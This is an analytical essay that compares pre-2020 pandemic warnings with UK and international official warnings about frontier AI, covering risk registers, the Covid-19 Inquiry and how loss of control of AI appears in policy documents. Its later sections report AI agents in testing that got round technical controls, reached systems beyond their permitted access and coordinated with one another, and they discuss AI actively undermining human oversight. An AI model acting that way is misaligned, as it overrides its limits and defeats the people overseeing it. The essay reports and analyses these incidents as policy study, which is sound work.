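# Pandemic warnings before COVID-19 and official warnings about advanced AI: what the comparison shows and where it breaks down

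## The comparison and the terms it depends on

Before 2020, many governments listed a pandemic among the gravest emergencies their countries could face. When COVID-19 arrived, many of them lacked much of what their own warnings implied they would need. Governments now warn about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time. Officials, researchers and campaigners ask whether governments are again failing to act on their own warnings.

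The United Kingdom is a convenient place to begin because it publishes its warnings in a standard form, with likelihoods, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has examined what the state did about its pandemic warning.

### How a national risk register works

A national risk register is a government's published list of the emergencies it thinks could seriously harm the country. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates British emergency planning, published the current UK edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), in July 2026. It contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. On the register's web page, the Cabinet Office describes it as the external version of a longer document, the National Security Risk Assessment. That assessment is secret, but government departments work from it, and the Cabinet Office also shares it with local resilience forums, the regional groups in which councils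 and emergency services plan together.

Each risk has an owner, usually a government department, whose first job is to describe a reasonable worst-case scenario. According to an internal guide to the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, the scenario should be "challenging yet plausible". Planners discard the most extreme variants and base the scale of preparation on those that remain. In the 2026 pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill. This is not a forecast, as the UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) explains, and a real outbreak could be milder or worse. All the later scoring refers to the scenario, so a department that describes the wrong event will score and plan for the wrong event, however careful it is afterwards.

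The owner then estimates how likely the scenario is to happen at least once within a set period. In its *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), the Cabinet Office gives five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts. For an attack, analysts weigh the intent of the attackers against their capability and the vulnerability of the target. The percentage that comes out falls into one of five bands:

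| Likelihood score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | above 25% |

Each step up the likelihood scale is roughly a fivefold increase. The top band starts at only 25% because everything on the list is fairly unlikely. Impact is also scored from 1 to 5, combining scores on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment. Officials attach a confidence rating to both the likelihood and impact scores, and experts inside and outside government challenge the scores.

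In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the Cabinet Office gives a future pandemic an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 4, meaning a 5–25% chance over five years, or about 1–6% a year if the chance is the same every year. At those odds, 75–95% of five-year periods would pass without such a pandemic, so an official who neglected the risk would usually look right.

The scores cover only acute risks, which arrive as discrete emergencies such as floods or pandemics. The Cabinet Office treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-running challenge that builds over time, and groups it with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. According to the 2023 method, chronic risks mostly call for changes of strategy and policy, while acute risks may call for an emergency response. The government assesses chronic risks by a different method in a separate document, the Chronic Risks Analysis, so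 AI has no score to compare with the pandemic's 5 and 4. AI does enter the acute entries indirectly, because the Cabinet Office now requires risk owners to show how chronic risks feed into theirs. It gives the example that AI can automate cyberattacks and lower the skill they need. The Cabinet Office had already acknowledged in 2023 that AI had implications for both acute and chronic risks.

A hazard with a short history is also harder to assess. The internal guide from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry lists too little evidence among the factors that can prevent an assessment altogether.

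In an emergency, a lead government department takes charge of the risk. In an update on its response to the Inquiry, the UK Government gives the example of a national power cut. The energy department would work with the grid operator to restore supply, the health and education departments would deal with the effects on hospitals and schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate. The government has decided to keep this model, with a stronger role for the Cabinet Office, arguing that departments know their own sectors best.

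The scoring method ranks and describes risks, but it does not allocate money or set deadlines for finishing plans.

### Foreseeing, warning, preparing, responding

People often say that a government "saw it coming" without saying what it did next. Anticipating a threat and responding to it involve four activities, and a government can do one well and the next badly.

Foreseeing a danger means judging that a kind of event is plausible and having a rough idea of how bad it would be. Warning means telling someone who can act. An official warning is a statement by a government, or by a body it commissioned, that a named danger is serious enough to plan for. Preparing means putting plans, people, supplies and legal powers in place, and holding rehearsals, before the emergency begins. Responding means acting once it has begun.

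Things tend to go wrong in the handovers between these activities. In *Have we already forgotten the lessons of COVID-19?* (2026), Joi reports a warning research specialist's view that bureaucracy, political pressure and fragmented data systems can dilute an early alert before anyone acts on it. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee found a problem at a later stage, after the warnings had reached their audience and plans existed. In *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), it called the UK "seriously underprepared" and blamed fragmented leadership for the failure to turn national plans consistently into practical action.

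Separating the four terms also clarifies what counts as evidence. A document can prove that a government warned of a threat, but not that it prepared for one. Proving preparation requires a stockpile, a trained team, a statutory power or the record of an exercise, each dating from before the emergency. A bad outcome is also weak evidence that a government failed to prepare, since a well-prepared country can respond badly and an unprepared one can improvise.

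Recent British statements on AI are hard to classify because they combine warnings with reports of action. In the Cabinet Office's press release of 12 October, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warns that failures or misuse of autonomous systems could become far more serious. The release also reports some finished work, in which two pilot projects helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government computer systems. Despite the title, the rest is mostly plans. Officials are looking at how to respond to incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision), and they "will look at" how organisations might report near misses. Seven weeks later, during the response to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that was "enabled using AI tools",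 the prime minister reported the attack to parliament and warned of an AI "tipping point", according to Digital Journal's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026).

Prevention fits this scheme less well. Narayan also told AI companies not to release a system whose risks they cannot adequately control, which is an attempt to prevent the emergency. The pandemic scenario in the register starts from an outbreak and covers how the country would cope. Much AI policy aims at prevention, and the record of pandemic preparedness is a less direct guide to that work.

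### Who has compared AI with COVID-19, and for what purpose

In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), the fullest early use of the comparison in British policy. AI safety researchers had already argued in 2020 about what the pandemic implied for their field, but *Future Proof* asked the government for money and new posts. It defined extreme risks as high-impact threats with global reach, and concentrated on biological threats and AI because policymakers paid these less attention than climate change or nuclear weapons.

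Ord and colleagues made two arguments, one about cost and one about timing. By the estimate they used, COVID-19 had cost the UK more than £300 billion in 2020 alone, while they argued that tens of millions would be enough for a great deal of progress on extreme risks. Their proposals included £600,000 a year to track progress in AI research and £800,000 for a "red team" that would run frequent exercises to test government plans. On timing, they likened public concern after a disaster to an immune response, strong at first and then fading, and urged ministers to build lasting protections before it faded. They warned against "fighting the last war", meaning preparing only for another natural pandemic.

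The cost argument is sound but limited. A programme costing £50 million would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a single £300 billion loss by one part in 6,000. COVID-19 provides only the size of the loss in that calculation. It doesn't show whether a given AI programme would lower the chance of an AI disaster by even that much.

In *Future Proof*, Ord and colleagues also judged that the UK did reasonably well at identifying risks compared with other countries, but was weaker at making somebody accountable for addressing them. They proposed a Chief Risk Officer for government, which Axios, in *The world needs a chief risk officer*, picked out as the report's most important recommendation. Ord drew the same lesson in *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, telling a parliamentary committee that COVID-19 had exposed deficiencies in British planning for extreme risks in general. He asked for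 a deputy national security adviser to take charge of those risks. Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer's *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* (2022) returned to the theme.

By late 2026 the comparison had spread, and people were using it to make quite different claims. Neil Lawrence, the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge, told Times Radio after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that the country was heading for "something potentially as dramatic as Covid". He was talking about the scale of AI-enabled cyberattacks and national resilience. The essayist Fabio Vighi (2026), who quotes the remark in *Preparedness*, distrusts it because he thinks such warnings accustom the public to a coming shock and enrich the cybersecurity industry without addressing the economic conditions that produce the danger.

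The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* (2026) that AI makes pandemics more likely. A manual only gives instructions, but an AI model can coach a person through laboratory problems as a tutor would, which lets small groups do more. He concludes that governments should invest now in measures such as wastewater surveillance and libraries of vaccines developed in advance. Experts dispute how much danger AI adds. Honigsbaum's *Regulate or die!* (2026) compares the alarm over AI with earlier alarm over experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and cites several virologists and biologists who consider the danger AI adds modest or overblown.

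Tabarrok's is a claim about one hazard feeding another. The claim at issue here concerns governments: that they will treat warnings about AI as they treated warnings about a pandemic. Either could be true without the other. If AI turned out to add nothing to biological risk, ministers might still neglect a warning about loss of control, the situation in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain it. And if Tabarrok is right, a government could follow his advice in full and still have no plan for any AI emergency that did not involve a virus. (Some commentators take an opposite lesson from COVID-19, that frightened governments do too much.)

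### What the comparison has to show

The argument is that governments warned of a pandemic and then prepared poorly, so governments that now warn about AI will prepare poorly for it too. The warnings did not cause the poor preparation, however, so the conclusion follows only if whatever did cause it is also present in the case of AI.

The argument therefore needs the two cases to share a cause, not just to look alike. Vighi's essay lists three similarities between cyberattacks and COVID-19: malicious software spreads through connected networks as a pathogen spreads through a population, a large attack could shut down daily life as lockdowns did, and digital defences are underfunded, as public health systems were before 2020. The first two describe the hazard. They may help a planner imagine the damage, but they give no reason to expect ministers to ignore it. The third is more relevant, but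 underfunding is the result that needs explaining. This similarity would support a prediction if money was short in both cases because nobody in particular had to answer for the risk, but it would be a coincidence if the reasons were unrelated.

Weak accountability is a fairly promising candidate for a cause that carries over from pandemics to AI. *Future Proof* identified this weakness in 2021, and the Lords committee was still complaining of fragmented leadership in November 2026. The same government deals with both hazards, so a weakness in the government should carry over more readily than a cause that lies in the hazard, such as the long gaps between pandemics. Fading memory is a more doubtful candidate. Ord and colleagues expected concern to decline as COVID-19 receded, but no AI disaster on that scale has yet occurred, so officials' level of interest in AI must depend on something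 else.

Differences between the cases can make the outlook for AI worse or better. Pandemics have a historical record that a health department can point to when it asks for money, while a department responsible for an AI risk has much less to point to. Other differences may help. AI incidents can be small or large, which gives governments a chance to learn from the small ones, provided that they recognise them for what they are. Some preparations are also useful whatever the hazard. The Cabinet Office plans for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services, and a hospital's backup generator works equally well whether a storm or an AI agent has cut the power.

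Two cautions apply even to a well-made version of the argument. First, the pandemic is a single case, and people chose it because it went badly. People tend to forget dangers that a government warned about and then handled competently, so the famous precedents tend to make warnings seem to fail more often than they do. Second, the officials now dealing with AI know what happened in 2020, which might make them act sooner. It might also teach them mainly to prepare for the next pandemic, as Ord and colleagues feared.

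## What the pandemic warnings got right and what was done about them

Governments' pandemic warnings before 2020 were right about some things and badly wrong about others. Governments also prepared to some extent, though often for a different event from the one that came. Both premises of the comparison with AI, that the warnings were accurate and that governments did little about them, therefore need qualifying.

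### Five official warnings

The British record is the fullest, because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry could compel officials to hand over their papers. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, drew on them to describe the secret risk assessments behind the registers that the UK has published since 2008. (Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the Inquiry.)

The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute, drafted the German warning with other federal agencies, though people often credit it to parliament. The federal government (Bundesregierung) presented it to parliament in its yearly report on risks to the population, *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2012* (2013). Defense One's *We Were Warned*, written early in the pandemic, lists the annual threat assessments in which US intelligence agencies warned of the danger. The World Health Organization (WHO) published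 lists of the diseases that most urgently needed research. The last of the five warnings, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* (2019), came from an independent panel that WHO and the World Bank had convened the year before.

| Warning | What it predicted | Main errors and gaps | Preparation before 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK risk assessments, 2014–2019 | An influenza pandemic with 750,000–820,000 deaths; separately, a new infectious disease with a few hundred | Far too small a scale for anything but influenza | An influenza strategy, stockpiles, exercises, draft legislation |
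| German scenario, 2012 | A SARS-like virus from Asia, with 6 million people ill at the first peak and three waves over three years | A vaccine only after three years; all age groups hit equally | One committee discussion; a national pandemic plan in 2017 |
| US threat assessments, 2013–2019 | Mostly an influenza pandemic, with economic and political upheaval | Wrong type of virus | A White House pandemic unit, closed in 2018; an exercise for incoming officials in 2017 |
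| WHO research lists, 2017–2018 | Epidemics of SARS, MERS or an unknown "Disease X" | Meant to guide research, not to forecast | An international vaccine fund, which had raised $750 million by June 2019 |
| Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, 2019 | A lethal respiratory pandemic with 50–80 million deaths | A death toll two to four times too high | Almost none; only about three months remained |

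Not everything in the last column happened because of the warning beside it. For example, the Obama administration created the White House unit after the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, not because of a threat assessment. The Board's report is also poor evidence of neglect, because it called for seven sets of actions with targets for September 2020, more than eight months into the pandemic.

The German scenario is a better test, because seven years passed between the warning and the pandemic. The report called for a political evaluation, after its technical analysis, to decide which risks were acceptable and what to do about the others. In 2020 opposition members of parliament asked whether anyone had done this. The federal government replied in July that parliament's interior committee had discussed the report on 17 June 2013, and that it knew of no evaluation by the federal states, which are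 responsible for disaster protection. It also cited the 2017 pandemic plan, to which several ministries had contributed, and argued that the fictional virus differed substantially from the real one. That last argument has some merit, but the report also described shortages of protective equipment and hospitals forced to choose whom to treat, and preparing for those would have been worthwhile whichever virus arrived.

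### Right about the class, wrong about the type, thin on measures

All five warnings were right that a severe respiratory epidemic was likely enough to plan for. The note Matt Hancock received when he became British health secretary in July 2018 put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. That is about 14% over five years, within the 5–25% range the register still gives for a pandemic.

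Officials had a mixed record of predicting the type of virus. The German planners chose a coronavirus, and WHO listed two. British and American officials mostly expected influenza, and in the UK that mistake did harm because the estimates for other diseases were far too low. UK officials kept one scenario for pandemic influenza and another for any other new infectious disease. They based the second on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003 and, in the 2019 assessment, assumed it would cause 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths. Their expert committee had called such an outbreak likely but said that nothing more could yet be estimated. By June 2023 the UK had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving COVID-19, over a thousand times the number in the scenario.

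Officials calculated the figure of 820,000 influenza deaths for a pandemic that nobody tried to stop. Lockdowns and vaccines held down the real toll of COVID-19, so the lower toll doesn't show that the estimate was too high.

The warnings were weakest on how to respond. The British influenza scenario left out countermeasures because their effect would depend on the virus. In the British scenario for other diseases, basic contact tracing brought the outbreak under control. British officials therefore had a plan to contain a small outbreak but not a large one, and COVID-19 fell between the two scenarios. German planners considered countermeasures, but in their scenario the virus spreads even though the authorities act quickly. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board listed measures such as school closures, along with vaccines and antiviral drugs, among the subjects that needed more research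 and planning.

Hancock told the Inquiry that neglecting containment was a significantly bigger error than expecting the wrong virus. He had an interest in saying so, since it put the blank on a doctrine he had inherited, although he had then left it in place for eighteen months. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said he "half" agreed with the criticism of the doctrine. The German case gives Hancock some support, because planners there named the right family of virus and it is hard to find much that changed as a result.

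### What the UK Inquiry found

Hallett's main finding is that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The country had one pandemic strategy, which the Department of Health published in 2011 and never updated. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that up to 2.5% of those would die, which means up to 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. The stated aim was to cope with 210,000–315,000 additional deaths in as little as fifteen weeks. The department thought a new virus would almost certainly spread whatever anyone did, so it gave little thought to slowing the spread and none to suppressing it.

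Officials summed up the strategy's supposed flexibility as "ready for flu, ready for anything". In November 2018, and again a year later, they noted that the strategy needed a "refresh", by which they meant minor changes. When COVID-19 arrived, ministers improvised a national lockdown, for which no one had written guidelines, instead of applying or adapting the strategy.

The exercises produced better information than the strategy did. In February 2016 health officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease that had recently caused a serious outbreak in South Korea. The exercise produced twelve actions, including a plan to scale up testing, a briefing on the South Korean outbreak, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The Department of Health never assigned these actions to anyone, and officials did not complete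 the briefing or the work on quarantine.

Exercise Cygnus followed in October 2016, when more than 950 people spent three days rehearsing an influenza pandemic. They concluded that British plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe one. Ministers set up a board to fix the problems, but it did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

No exercise in any of the four UK nations rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Public Health England, the agency that would have run much of the work, used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases. It could test for a new disease and trace contacts only in small numbers, and it had no way to expand quickly. The Department of Health had begun to study how East Asian countries used quarantine, but paused the work while it reordered its priorities. The specialist centres for dangerous airborne diseases had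 eight beds in total.

Hallett also found that groupthink often undermined the advice ministers received, and that advisers lacked the freedom to dissent. One piece of evidence is that Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer from 2010 to 2019, could not recall any debate about including pandemics other than influenza in the 2011 strategy. Experts across the Western world, not only in Britain, advised that influenza was the greatest large-scale health threat. Hallett accepts that it was and still is, but she criticises officials for planning only for influenza.

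Hallett rejects several government departments' description of COVID-19 as a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable foresight, because SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do. But she agrees with two of her expert witnesses that it would have been unreasonable to expect full preparation for an epidemic of this size from an unknown pathogen. It is therefore fair to criticise the UK for lacking a system it could expand, but not for failing to have mass testing ready on the first day.

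### Dahl's argument about broad warnings

Erik Dahl, who wrote a book on COVID-19 as an intelligence failure, thinks that warnings of this kind were never likely to work. In an essay for Just Security, he distinguishes strategic warnings about a kind of danger from tactical intelligence about a particular threat as it arises. Leaders receive strategic warnings about many dangers at once. In January 2019 Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, warned of a pandemic in an assessment that also covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, great-power competition and environmental change, so a policymaker who wanted to act on it would not have known where to start.

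Dahl argues that leaders act when they have specific intelligence and trust the people who bring it. Leaders had neither in early 2020. A briefer told President Trump on 23 January that the virus did not appear very deadly. A Senate committee later found that American disease surveillance had missed at least half of the cases that entered the country in January and February. Like many leaders elsewhere, Trump disregarded early warnings. Dahl sees the same pattern in Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001, when there were many general warnings but the specific ones came too late.

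This explains the slow reactions of early 2020 better than it explains the missing preparation. The preparedness researcher Eric Toner told Defense One that laboratories, trained staff and stockpiles take years to build. Even excellent intelligence in January 2020 would therefore have come too late for most of them. Governments that act only on specific intelligence will never have them in time. Sometimes governments do act without it. The UK stockpiled medical supplies for influenza, and several governments and charities founded the vaccine fund in 2017 without knowing which epidemic would come next.

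The British papers also show that work could stop even when ministers took the warning seriously. In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza, and Theresa May, then prime minister, noted that it was the greatest risk the country faced. The committee asked officials to consider more radical ways of controlling transmission, and whether people in non-essential jobs should stay at home. These were roughly the right things to ask for, but the work plan that officials drew up two months later included neither. The committee never met again, and nobody seems to have checked what became of its requests.

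Dahl's examples are also all disasters, so they cannot show how often a broad warning led to quiet precautions instead.

### False alarms and mild pandemics

A similar problem affects the whole case, since people remember the pandemic warnings because a pandemic came. In 1976, after a swine influenza virus infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey and killed one of them, the US government set out to vaccinate the entire population. The virus never spread beyond the base, and the government stopped the programme after vaccinating more than 40 million people, because some of them had developed a paralysing nerve disorder.

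In 2009 a different swine influenza did cause a pandemic. It came a year after the first public register and was an influenza pandemic, as British officials had forecast, but it was mild. It officially killed 457 people in the UK, fewer than influenza kills in a typical winter, and much of the stockpiled vaccine and protective equipment went unused. Hallett believes that it gave the UK a false sense of security, although a 2010 review had cautioned that a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff.

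These cases weaken the claim that anyone who read the warnings should have known what was coming, but they don't show that the warnings were wrong. A 3% annual chance implies long quiet periods, and most pandemics may be mild. Even if only one in ten reached the British worst case of 750,000 deaths, the expected loss would be more than 2,000 lives a year, which is enough to justify a good deal of preparation. But overreacting to false alarms costs money and, as Hallett notes, makes people cynical about the next alarm.

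### Governments that thought they were ready

The UK often acted on pandemic warnings and wrongly believed it had done enough, which is different from ignoring them. In 2019 people in the UK and abroad widely believed that it was among the best-prepared countries in the world. Hallett called this belief "dangerously mistaken" when she published her report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Hancock testified that he had been reassured to learn that a board was following up Exercise Cygnus.

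Some of the reassurance had very little basis. From 2008 to 2019, the British risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked the government for this plan but received only interim documents from two health agencies, and Hallett is not convinced that a national plan ever existed.

A louder warning may help if a government has ignored earlier ones, but if it wrongly believes it is ready, someone needs to test its plans. Britain had tested its plans, so its officials cannot defend themselves entirely by saying they were honestly mistaken. Participants in Exercise Cygnus had written that the plans were insufficient, but when ministers met four months later, the minutes did not mention that conclusion.

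### Whether preparation saved lives

For a while, preparation appeared to have made no difference to how countries fared against COVID-19. The Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University published with partners in 2019, scored 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, but both later had very high death tolls. Abbey and colleagues, writing in *PLOS ONE* in 2020, compared members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found that the index did not predict how well they had handled the first months of the pandemic. Other early studies found that countries with higher scores had reported more deaths.

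Two features of the data could produce that result even if preparation helped. Countries with high scores tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people. They also tend to count deaths more completely. Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct for both in a 2023 paper in *BMJ Global Health*. They used estimates of excess mortality (deaths above the number expected in normal times) instead of reported deaths, and adjusted for age and national income. Higher scores were then associated with fewer deaths, but this held for only one of the sets of estimates they tried and disappeared with those from WHO and *The Economist*.

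The later work is therefore enough to reject the early conclusion that preparation was useless, but it only modestly supports the conclusion that preparation helped. The index may also be too broad to settle the matter. South Korea and Taiwan had expanded their capacity to test and isolate people after earlier coronavirus outbreaks. They used it from the first weeks of 2020 and limited the spread. They are only two countries, and Hallett picked them out after the event. However, they had the capacity that the UK lacked when the index ranked it second in the world.

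## What governments now say about AI risk in their registers and assessments

Despite its faults, the British pandemic entry gave officials a basis for planning because it had a scenario, a likelihood, an impact score, an owner and a set of measures. Official documents about AI include most of these when they cover attackers using AI as a tool, but very few when they cover AI systems that escape human control, although ministers now warn about that danger in strong terms.

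### From the 2023 register to the Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK government's 2023 *National Risk Register* called AI a chronic risk. In the foreword, a minister wrote that technologies such as AI brought opportunities but also "a number of risks". OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, reported that the UK had never before officially classed AI as a security threat. The register also raised its impact rating for cyberattacks from limited to moderate, one step up the five-point scale.

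The British government has acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI since November 2023, when it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and signed the resulting declaration. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, the signatories warned of substantial risks from misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second risk is that an AI system might pursue something its makers did not want, and they might be unable to stop it.

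The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 long-term risks and treats AI more fully. Its four pages on AI focus on frontier models and mostly discuss misuse and gradual social change. Officials mention biased decisions, convincing disinformation, fraud and easier cyberattacks. They also expect automation to disrupt some industries and perhaps reduce income tax receipts. In the longer term, they see a possible AI arms race between countries, which would make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse.

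The most prominent number in these pages is the doubling time for the computing power used to train AI models, given as three to four months. At that rate, it would grow eight to sixteen times a year. Officials present this as the current rate, but their source is a 2023 review. Their examples of what AI can do, such as passing exams and making images from text prompts, were also rather dated by mid-2025.

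The four pages don't describe an AI system escaping human control. The closest statement is that AI may advance faster than safety measures. This omission is surprising because the government had signed the Bletchley Declaration twenty months earlier.

The method may partly explain the gap. The Government Office for Science and the Cabinet Office reviewed the literature, held workshops to imagine possible futures, and then mapped which risks would make others worse. The map links AI to five other chronic risks and two acute ones. The acute risks are cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and in both a person uses AI to do harm. An accident that begins with the AI system itself has no obvious place on such a map unless it is already a listed risk.

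The AI pages give no likelihood or impact score and name no risk owner. The three measures they give as examples are all institutions: the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government; a health service AI laboratory; and a research laboratory for AI security. Officials caution that the examples throughout the document may not represent current policy. They wrote it mainly to help organisations think ahead, and it includes instructions for a workshop, with a sample scenario in which AI-designed ransomware spreads while firms cannot find enough cyber specialists. Ministers plan a new edition before the current parliament ends, which could be as late as 2029.

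### The answer of February 2026

In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer for the Cabinet Office, did not say whether it would. He replied that the government keeps all the register's scenarios under review and that the 2025 edition mentioned AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which covered the full range of AI risks, including loss of control.

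So officials had identified the danger and written scenarios for it, which is more than the *Chronic Risks Analysis* suggests. But Jarvis gave no likelihood, impact or measures, so his answer could not tell a hospital manager or council emergency planner what to prepare for. The Covid-19 Inquiry never obtained the national SARS plan, which is a reason to want more than a reference to another document. We do at least know that the Central AI Risk Function holds the AI register. According to the House of Lords Library, the science department set up the function in autumn 2023 to coordinate work on reducing AI risks, including loss of control.

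Officials also needed to agree on what "loss of control" meant. In July 2025 the research organisation RAND Europe had advised, in a report for the government, that governments and developers should agree on a definition and on criteria for detecting it. A member of parliament then asked how the science department defined the term and whether other departments used the same definition. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied in March that many experts took the possibility seriously, and pointed to research at the AI Security Institute. By October the Cabinet Office was publicly using a short definition, "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". Planners would also need to know how severe and how lasting the evasion had to be before it counted as an emergency.

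### AI in the 2026 register

The July 2026 register contains 95 risks, counting its linked scenarios. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) says seven of them are new, though that announcement and the official guide together name eight. The additions include cyberattacks on data centres and other data infrastructure, on water infrastructure and on police systems. Neither document mentions an acute entry for AI. The Cabinet Office still treats AI only as something that can worsen other emergencies.

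This works quite well for cyberattacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the new water scenario, in which an attacker installs destructive malware in a water company's control systems. The company can no longer monitor or control its equipment. Supplies and wastewater services fail for a large population, people die, and recovery takes months. The entry has scores for likelihood and impact, so if AI makes such attacks easier, the department responsible can raise the likelihood score without needing a general account of AI risk.

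Several changes in this edition followed actual failures or attacks. The Cabinet Office added "digital resilience failure" after the global IT outage of July 2024, and revised the entry on national power cuts after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. It based the water scenario partly on reported attacks on the sector. This approach is sensible because real events give officials evidence for a scenario, but it puts hazards with few past events at a disadvantage. The government did not report the summer's AI agent incidents to parliament until September 2026, after the new register was published. The next edition will therefore be a better test of whether officials are willing to give AI its own entry.

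### Stronger warnings from ministers and MI5

The register's treatment of AI changed little, but officials' public statements became much more direct. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke of potential future risks from autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting a Hollywood film scenario, but thought it would be "reckless to ignore the potential" for AI to cause harm.

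Eleven months later, in a government statement to parliament titled *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) described AI agents that had got round technical controls, reached real systems they were not supposed to reach, and in one case coordinated with hundreds of others over several days. He warned that if AI advanced faster than the techniques for controlling it, the result could be "a significant risk to public safety and national security". But he added that all the incidents arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered, and that good existing security practice would almost certainly have prevented them.

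The prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems improve themselves without human direction, in ways that people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling. Burnham based this on conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair.

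Both statements are official warnings, and Burnham's is about as prominent as a British warning can be. But neither minister estimated how likely an emergency is, how many people it might affect, which services would fail or how long recovery would take. A pandemic planner can start by assuming that half the population falls ill, whereas Burnham's tipping point is a stage in a technology's development, and planners would still have to work out which emergencies might follow from it.

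### International and American assessments

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing governments have to a common reference on AI risk. About 30 countries commissioned the first edition, published in January 2025, and the House of Lords Library relies on it to explain how people might lose control of AI. Loss of control is passive when people stop exercising proper oversight, perhaps because AI decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, because they trust automated decisions too much, or because competitors are automating too. It is active when an AI system undermines human control, either because somebody designed it to or because its goals differ from those its developers intended.

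A planner could treat passive and active loss of control as two quite different scenarios. Passive loss of control would probably be gradual, which fits the chronic label well, while active loss of control might be sudden. The briefing reports that experts disagree about when, if ever, the active kind will become a significant risk, though in early 2026 they agreed that existing systems could not yet undermine human control. The incidents Narayan described weaken that judgement somewhat but don't quite overturn it, because escaping from a test environment is a smaller feat than keeping control from people who are trying to take it back.

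Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* highlights deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks from the report's 2026 edition. The International AI Safety Report names no department to take charge, which is reasonable for a review of research written for governments.

AI is a major theme of the US intelligence agencies' latest annual threat assessment. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the agencies discuss AI's use in combat and its importance for economic competition, but leave out disinformation, which British officials stress. The agencies' annual assessments also warned of a pandemic before 2020, but in long lists that gave policymakers little idea where to start.

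In 2022, Congress required a more focused assessment, one of global catastrophic risks, which RAND delivered in October 2024. It covers AI together with severe pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts, and it includes the disempowerment of humanity among the things AI might cause. The assessment therefore treats AI as a possible catastrophe in its own right, which the British register has not done.

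American agencies have identified AI risks but had trouble measuring them. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 17 assessments of AI's potential effects on critical infrastructure sectors. According to FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government's AI risk assessments, watchdog says*, 16 of them considered potential risks, but none measured both the likelihood and the severity of a harm. GAO recommended better guidance and a better template. The Department of Homeland Security replied that it had paused the underlying policy for review because of a March 2025 executive order, and GAO left the recommendation open.

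### The documents beside the pandemic entry

| Document | Scenario | Likelihood | Impact | Owner | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office, pandemic entry, 2026 | Half the population falls ill | 5–25% over five years | 5 out of 5 | Health department | A new strategy, with about £1 billion for health protection |
| Cyberattack on water infrastructure, 2026, as told by Infosecurity Magazine | Malware disables a water company's control systems | Scored | Scored | A lead department | Official advice on contingency plans for losing water |
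| UK government, *Chronic Risks Analysis*, AI pages, 2025 | Several trends, no single event | None | None | None named | Three institutions, as examples |
| Science department's AI risk register, as told by Jarvis | Includes loss of control | Not stated | Not stated | Science department | Not stated |
| Prime Minister's Office, November 2026 | AI that improves itself without human direction | None | None | A new cabinet committee | Proposed international rules, a review of cyber defences |

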